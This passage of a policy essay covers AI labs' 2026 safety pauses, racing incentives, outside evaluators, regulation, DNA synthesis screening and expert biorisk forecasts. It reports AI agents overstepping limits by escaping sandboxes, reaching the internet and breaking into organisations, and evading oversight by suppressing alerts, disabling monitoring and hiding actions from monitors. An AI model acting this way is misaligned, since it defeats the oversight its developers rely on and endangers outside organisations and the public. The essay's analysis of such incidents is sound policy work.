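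Anthropic's first pause followed a similar accident. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described the evaluations it had halted and the environments, or simulated settings where a model practises, that it had paused. By November it was reporting how well Mythos 5.2 found software flaws, so it had resumed at least some cyber testing.

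OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training is the best documented case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents found, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted training.

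This is close to how a conditional pause should work, because OpenAI stopped, looked for the fault, found others and repaired them. But OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

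Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope and would miss its planned October release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. If the newer model fixed the problem, that is a modest success for testing before release. OpenAI lost one version and a few weeks of sales but did not have to give up the product.

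### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced the last two measures on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that he stressed the delay to pretraining was proactive and did not follow a security incident. Diario TI notes that he presents the delay as an experiment and not a permanent commitment. He may extend it if he is dissatisfied with progress in January.

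UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens have moved, and more than 100 others are following. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. This security work may do more than any other measure in the table to stop thieves from using stolen models to cause biological harm.

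However, the delay probably slows AI very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the later run with better methods. Amodei acknowledges that smaller projects will make up some of the lost time, but says they will not make up nearly all of it.

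Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones would matter more. He estimates that keeping this wait as AI took over more research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are uncertain, come from one model of AI progress, and do not measure biological danger. They do show why the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it slows development.

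Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. But the post also cites good evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

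The same post notes that Anthropic still released its products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic delayed a future model and is holding back its newer models. Investors seem not to have minded. The shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

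### How much a few short pauses prove

These cases show that companies sometimes stop for safety. OpenAI twice interrupted work it considered commercially valuable, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A company that cared only about being first would probably have kept training while it repaired its sandboxes.

They are much weaker evidence that companies will stop whenever safety requires it. The public hears when a company pauses, but may never hear when one should have paused and didn't. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents" at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's record for the year contains two training pauses and one shelved release. Many of the 80 incidents may have been too minor to justify stopping, or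 the company may have found them only later, but outsiders have no list to check.

The pauses were also short enough for the companies to bear. OpenAI lost no more than a few weeks of training to any of its pauses. Amodei claims that Anthropic made a larger sacrifice, writing on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was selling other models during those months, and a fixed group of companies was using Mythos from April. Still, four months is a long time in this industry, and the delay is the best single piece of evidence that a company will accept a real commercial loss.

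A harder test would be a fault that took a year to fix while a competitor moved ahead. Nobody knows what either company would do then, though Anthropic says in its policy that it might not stop.

Financial incentives complicate the evidence. A company about to sell shares has reason both to look responsible and to keep its newest products on the market, and Anthropic did both in autumn 2026. Tech Trenches sees a pattern of AI warnings coming close to product launches or fundraising, but admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. AI companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any announcement would fall near one of these events.

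### No pause for biology

Four of the six measures followed accidents or tests in which AI agents broke into computers, reached the internet or ignored limits on a task. Anthropic describes its pretraining delay as a precaution and is holding back some newer models while it improves its filters against misuse. None of the six is known to have followed a discovery about biological weapons.

One reason is that failures of control leave clearer evidence than biological misuse does. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked its servers, and OpenAI could check its logs to see what its agents had done. A customer who got dangerous help with biology might leave only an ordinary-looking conversation. Companies mostly learn about biological danger from tests, and a worrying test score is easier to ignore than a break-in at another company. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out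 dangerous help from Claude Opus 4, it added its ASL-3 protections and released the model. Its policy at the time did not require it to pause as long as those protections were ready, so its promise to stop was never really tested in biology before Anthropic withdrew it.

The record is still somewhat relevant to biology because it shows that these companies can halt a large training run, move staff to the problem and start again without collapsing. The same managers could use the same procedures if tests showed that the next model could design a pathogen that could cause a new pandemic.

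Pausing training would not fix failed filters on a model already on sale. The company would have to tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos off the market in June, but this withdrawal, the most prominent of the year, followed government export controls rather than the company's own safety policy.

Anthropic's release hold comes closest to testing whether a company will slow down when safety requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work can keep up. Tech Trenches adds that the hold covers some newer models and will last until the classifiers that catch misuse improve. Defenders of open sale say a company should do this, finishing the safeguards before it sells. The hold would be much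 more convincing if Anthropic published the error rate that its classifiers must reach. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the company met its standard or lowered it.

### Why each company fears slowing alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose to slow down or race. The table gives **invented scores** for how good each outcome is from each company's own point of view, counting its profits, influence and safety together. A's score comes first.

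| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Amodei and others have compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two companies, A and B, each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, so both prefer slowing together to racing together. But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they both race and get 1 each.

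A law can change the scores. Suppose it penalizes racing by 2 points. A company that races while the other slows now gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is worse than the 3 it would get by slowing. If both race, each gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by slowing alone. Slowing is now better in both cases, but only if inspectors detect racing often enough. If they detect it only 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point a company gains by racing. They would have to detect it more than half the time, or the penalty would have to be larger.

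Verification can help even without a penalty, because the companies make this choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose each month for ten months, with the scores in the table, and A slows until it sees B racing, then races too. If B slows throughout, it gets 10 × 3 = 30. If B races from the start and A notices after one month, B gets 4 + 9 × 1 = 13. Racing from the start gives B a higher score than slowing only if B can hide it for about seven months, for a total of 7 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 31.

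One exception is the last month of the game, when B can race without fear of retaliation because A has no time left to respond. A company that believed it was months away from an unbeatable lead might reason the same way, so verification may fail at the most dangerous moment unless it is backed by law.

A shared accident can change the scores too. Suppose both companies see agents escape and decide that racing ahead alone is worth only 2. A then does best by doing whatever B does, since slowing together is worth 3. Neither company wants to cheat anymore, but each must believe that the other will slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing gives A an average of 3*q*, while racing gives it 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Slowing is better when *q* is above 50%. In this version, public commitments and outside evaluators might be enough, because A only needs to be reasonably confident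 that B will slow.

The Hugging Face attack may have moved the companies somewhat closer to this second game. Amodei named it as one of his reasons for slowing down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him the same month. But neither company waited for the other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra during the month in which Anthropic had planned to start pretraining.

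The simple game also predicts that neither company would slow down alone, but both did. The most likely explanation is that a company loses little by pausing briefly, and that escaped agents endanger the company that owns them. OpenAI needed working sandboxes for its own protection. Bioweapons would mostly harm people outside the company, so it has less selfish reason to stop, although lawsuits and public anger would give it some.

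Real races also have more than two players. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, and each extra company makes cheating harder to notice. Suppliers' interests matter too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, does not accept that the industry needs to slow down.

An agreement to slow down might be illegal, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News. The companies may therefore need a law that permits coordination as well as one that punishes cheating. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down would save the companies money, because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, they have a stronger incentive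 to agree, but the public would have reason to ask whether they were slowing down for safety or for profit.

### Inviting outsiders in

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). In the game above, the accord adds some verification but no penalty.

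OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four independent evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study selected models, some of them unreleased, to see whether they could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
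- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is training them, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it discovers.

Depending on the task, evaluators inside a company can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers. This is much better than reading a system card. It could also make it possible to check a pause, which critics say nobody can do, because the evaluators would see whether a training run had stopped.

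The four tasks will test whether OpenAI can control and monitor its models, but none of them concerns biology. Judging whether the biology filters work would require different evidence, such as how many dangerous questions the filters miss and what happens to accounts that ask them.

METR carried out one such assessment inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, Tech Trenches reports. METR concluded that the models' ability at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

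thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised, because both also want to protect trade secrets. That is a legitimate business concern, and it will not go away as long as outsiders depend on the company's permission. An evaluator who finds something alarming can publish it, if the agreement allows, but cannot stop a training run or a sale.

### California's lawsuit

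On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He argues that OpenAI's carelessness makes the company a public nuisance and that its assurances about safety deceived people, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

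Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $200,000, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count far more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

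By Bonta's account, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That was within days of the restart after the September pause. OpenAI may have found and fixed the problem during the pause, but the timing shows why a company's own statement that it is ready to resume is not enough.

These are allegations, and OpenAI will contest them. Even if Bonta wins, the process will be slow. He sued in November over an attack in July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in between, and GPT-6.2 Astra the day after he sued. Lawsuits can make companies more careful because they may have to pay later, but a judge is unlikely to act quickly enough to stop a particular launch.

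### Laws that could stop a release

Existing laws give officials few ways to stop a dangerous model before it goes on sale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can fine companies that break the law, but SB 53 does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the policy describing its own standards. The state could then enforce only the compliance framework, even if the public had been relying on promises in the other policy.

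New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model that poses a serious systemic risk to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and to fine a developer that refuses. These powers apply to sales in the EU, so a model withdrawn there could still be sold in the United States.

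In the United States, the federal screening that the administration ordered in June could delay selected models by up to 30 days. Export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose, are the only federal power that removed a leading model from sale in 2026.

On 30 November both companies pointed to their own pauses and asked for more, Grande (2026) reported. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. A developer would have to show that it could manage the risks at one level of ability before moving to the next. UA.News points out that they did not explain what role government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In terms of the game, they proposed that companies slow together but specified no penalty for racing.

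Their suggested measure of ability, perplexity, needs work too. It reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it as an industry standard eight days earlier, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), but he concedes that companies calculate it differently. Perplexity would also be a poor guide to biological danger, because a company can make a model much weaker in virology without greatly changing how well it predicts text in general.

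Amodei asked for a law with real penalties. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants government to be able to block the training, internal use and sale of models. He would also hold companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. Lifland expects many disputed decisions but still supports the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than government to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

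A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, was considerably weaker. Tech Trenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, although an Anthropic policy official soon promised to revise that part. Amodei may have changed his mind in the six weeks between the leak and his essay, or the company may ask for less in private than in public.

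The difference is especially important for biology. A pandemic would easily kill more than 50 people, but a government lawyer would struggle to prove that one was imminent. Even Anthropic has been unable to determine whether its models can help an amateur make a weapon. A judge who had to wait for proof of an imminent attack could almost never stop such a model in time. A regulator who could require proof that the safeguards work would be able to test them before the model was sold.

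## What defences outside the model could do, and what forecasters expect

Somebody who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to obtain materials, work unnoticed and release something that doctors cannot quickly contain. Defenders can step in at each of these points, whichever model the attacker used. Screening DNA orders, for example, hinders both a Fable customer who got past the filters and someone using a downloaded model that no company can monitor. If such defences were strong enough, selling a model whose safeguards sometimes fail would add little danger.

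### Checking DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule chemically. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks considers these orders the clearest point to intervene, because DNA is the only supply needed that points to a particular kind of virus. The other supplies have routine medical and industrial uses worldwide.

Synthesis screening checks both the sequence and the customer. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers usually compare an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, they review the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

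Private companies began to develop screening for DNA orders after scientists built a virus chemically in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Screening is still mostly voluntary. It costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, wants Congress to make screening compulsory. His company would gain if its rivals had to bear the same costs, but the incentive to skip screening that he describes is real.

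The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for a similar law in June 2026, in an open letter that FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. Signing it was easy for them because DNA suppliers would do most of the work.

At Sentinel Bio, one of the funders of the main laboratory trial, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order, then

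0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of all suppliers would stop it. In the invented example used earlier, which had 0.01 expected attacks a year, stopping 72% of them would leave 0.0028. That is a large improvement, though smaller than the nine-in-ten reduction in the example.

The calculation assumes that an attacker picks one supplier at random. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would go to one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want public information not to reveal which suppliers those are. An attacker might also try twice. The chance that at least one of two orders gets through is 1 − 0.72² ≈ 48%, so a refusal protects people much better if the supplier reports it.

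### When AI redesigns the sequence

Screening by resemblance works less well if AI can design a molecule that does the same job as a known one without looking much like it. A study in *Science* in October 2025 tested this on computers and found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The software's makers released fixes before the study appeared.

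This is an encouraging way for a defence to fail, because friendly researchers found the gap and the repair came quickly. But the repair covers only the kinds of redesign that someone has thought to test. Somebody also has to pay for the next update, check that it works and make sure suppliers install it.

Regulators have had trouble turning this into a rule. The United States was due to start judging sequences by what they do, rather than what they resemble, on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued the promised guidance, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). A supplier can check for resemblance in a database, but scientists often cannot yet predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do in a living thing.

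Google DeepMind has proposed watermarking AI-designed proteins as a supplementary check, and Hindustan Times describes an early demonstration. The watermark might help trace a design back to the tool that made it, but it would do little against an attacker who chose a tool without one.

### The new American rules

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on synthesis screening to replace a weaker framework from 2024. Recipients of federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The government will phase the policy in until October 2027. To qualify, a supplier must do four things, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

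- run every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of a sequence) through approved screening software;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and send suppliers its own test orders, whereas the old framework accepted suppliers' assurances. AI companies' biology filters get less outside testing than this. A benchtop machine must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, except for limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against everyone there.

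Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some key terms vague and worried about orders below the length limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising DNA. The policy also covers only new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back the many already in laboratories, but they don't have to.

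The biggest gap in the rules is that they bind only scientists with federal grants, whereas the argument against open sale is mainly about people with no grant or institution. The rules affect those people only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Large suppliers may well do so, because it is simpler than running two systems, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to screen anyone.

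Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close this gap. One, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, would tell the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the bills, with tests that include AI-designed sequences, and pass the result early in its next term. A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later administration could revise by itself.

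Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep their American customers. This should help with companies that want to sell to the United States, but an attacker would probably look for other suppliers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

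### Attackers who can be blocked and attackers who must be deterred

In August 2026, RAND published an analysis of nine defences that it wants governments and companies to build together. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that RAND sorted attackers into six types, from a person or small group with few resources to a state with science nearly as advanced as America's.

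Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, who depends on others for both. It does much less to hinder a state programme, which can make its own DNA, train its own staff and run an open-weight model on its own computers. Deterrence works better on a government, which has a country to protect, than on a fanatic, who may not care if others retaliate.

This distinction helps the case for open sale. The additional attackers who might get help from a publicly sold model are mostly amateurs and small groups, whom physical controls stop best. A state gains much less from access to Fable because it already has experts. If controls on materials were good, they would protect the public most in the cases where open sale does the most harm.

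According to ScholarPeer, a rich group with an extreme ideology is hard to block because of its money and hard to deter because of its ideology. Aum Shinrikyo had a good deal of both. Few such groups exist, but defenders cannot rely on blocking or deterrence alone against them, so defenders would need to detect these groups' preparations for an attack.

Cooperation might help most with detection. An AI company may have a few odd conversations on record, a DNA supplier one odd order, and a government agency a tip about a person. None of them would act on its own information alone, but RAND thinks that pooling it could reveal a pattern. The drawback is that companies would have to pass information about customers, most of them innocent, to one another or to the state.

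Deterrence also depends on working out who was responsible, because a government that expects to escape blame has less to fear from threats of retaliation. Identifying the source has been difficult in the past. When a leak from a Soviet military plant killed dozens of people in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and investigators established the real source only later by mapping where the victims had been. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still does not consider the United States fully ready to identify the culprit in the next attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

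RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, Axios reports. A state gains less from releasing a disease if its enemy can contain it. This deterrent works even if nobody identifies the attacker, but it won't discourage someone who would be satisfied with a few thousand deaths.

RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She also wants to limit access to the biological data most useful for weapons, while building large new datasets for curing diseases. Such limits would disadvantage scientists outside the approved institutions, much as vetted access to models does.

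The plan's main weakness is the time it needs. The hardest of the nine defences would take more than four years to build, so the full set would not be ready before late 2030 even if work began immediately, in August 2026. Several of the defences would also be weaker if the United States acted alone.

The bioengineer in *War on the Rocks* agrees with much of this but doubts that slowing frontier models or improving their safeguards would do much to reduce biological risk. The bioengineer argues that the important tools for designing viruses are specialised models, which are harder to slow down because they cost far less to build than Claude or GPT. If so, defences outside the model deserve most of the effort. That is a good reason to fund screening, but a weaker reason to neglect chatbots, which may be able to run these tools for amateurs.

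### Britain's laboratory and the slowness of physical defences

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 and will put £100 million into it. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. Their contribution is computing, credits for using their models, privileged access and technical help, according to the government text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reposted. Google DeepMind will contribute research.

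The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first jobs are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It may struggle to stay independent because its tools come largely from two companies that sell AI models. But it won't be assessing those models, since Britain already has the AI Security Institute for that and gave it another £120 million in the same package.

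AI can speed up design much more than trials or construction. In June 2025, the British government said it would spend £1 billion on a national biosecurity centre in Surrey to help detect dangerous diseases early. Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm* reports that the centre should begin operating in the 2033–34 financial year. That is almost eight years after the announcement, far longer than any estimate of the adaptation buffer. By contrast, the companies that patched their DNA screening software did so before the study of its faults was published.

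Detection has a similar problem, because a sensor is useful only where someone has installed it. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends upgrading wastewater and air monitoring across the United States, including in rural areas. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard way to identify it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

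Governments can remove some of these delays by building things before they need them. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) notes that Britain has opened a vaccine factory run by Moderna at Harwell, so it will not have to build one during an epidemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that data, test sites and trained staff should also be in place before they are needed.

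Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospitals in any case, because a natural pandemic would require them too. Even people who think the danger from chatbots is exaggerated could support this spending. It is also the only defence discussed here that would help after an attacker had got past all the others.

### What the forecasters predicted

How much these defences would reduce the danger is a matter of judgement. The best attempt to collect such judgements is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. More than half of the experts reported expertise in both laboratory biology and biosecurity, and 78% had doctorates.

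The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then asked them to forecast again supposing that AI had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers. The last column of the table is calculated from those answers.

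| What the experts had to assume | Median risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a certain human virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% | 3.9% |

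To get the ten-year figure for an annual risk of 1.5%, take the 98.5% chance that a year passes without such an epidemic and multiply it by itself ten times:

1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14.

A small annual risk therefore adds up to about a one-in-seven chance over a decade. This calculation assumes that the annual risk stays constant, although the experts gave a figure only for 2028. In later years, better models would raise the annual risk and better defences would lower it.

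The protections lower the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. News reports tend to put the 0.4% next to the rise to 1.5%, but the researchers asked about protections in a different scenario. In that scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the ordinary risk, and the protections remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of that increase.

This is the most favourable evidence for the view that outside defences and safeguards could together make open sale tolerable. But the experts had to assume that companies would have effective protection against jailbreaks, that the law would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private, and that all the major economies would make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. As of December 2026, none of these conditions fully holds. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and the American rules on DNA screening do not cover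 buyers without federal funding.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers from a simple model that combines historical cases with expert opinion. In the model, if AI lets another 10% of people with science degrees make a virus of a certain difficulty and also helps them plan an attack, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the added 0.85%).

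These studies cover smaller disasters than RAND's, which considers only events at least about ten times as large as COVID-19. If COVID killed 30 million people, as Greenblatt assumed, RAND's threshold is about 300 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is 3,000 times lower, so its figures are of little use for estimating how likely a catastrophe on RAND's scale is.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

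OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on a test within months of the survey, though most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030. Their estimate of a 1.5% annual risk once this happened may have depended on what they imagined such a model could do in practice, so the risk may not have been 1.5% a year since then. An expert who expected the model to turn beginners into capable virologists would have given a high figure, but the laboratory trial, which included o3, later found no clear benefit for beginners. An expert who knew about both o3's early result and the trial might raise the estimate because AI is improving faster than expected, or lower it because the test measured less than it seemed to.

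The scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus is much further from anything researchers have observed. In the trial, about 5% of the beginners with models completed all the core tasks, which involved a harmless virus. So the 1.25% applies to a possible future, and the nine-tenths reduction is a guess about how much protections would help in that future.

Nobody will be able to check these forecasts for a long time, because a decade without the forecast event is likely whether the true risk is 0.3% a year (a 97% chance) or 1.5% a year (86%). Forecasters can therefore hardly learn from their mistakes here by comparing predictions with results, as they normally do.

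The experts could also share a bias, because people who work on biosecurity may have chosen the field when they were already worried. The superforecasters had less reason to be worried but gave similar answers, which makes the estimates more credible. Both groups, however, had misjudged how soon AI would match the virologists. A median also doesn't show that some people gave much higher or lower answers.

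Even so, the forecasts show what informed people think would reduce the risk. The experts expected the protections to bring the risk from a very capable model most of the way back to the ordinary level. This counts against the claim that no path with open sale could be safe, unless "safe" means no added risk at all. In the study's protected scenario, the added risk is 0.1 percentage points a year. If the epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the minimum in the question, that would mean 100 additional expected deaths a year. A larger epidemic would raise the number in proportion.

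The forecasts are less reassuring about timing, because the researchers told participants to assume that the protections were in place and didn't ask whether anyone would build them in time. Sentinel Bio's screening targets are for 2030. That date would have suited the experts' original expectations of when AI would match the virologists, but the model that did so came out in 2025.
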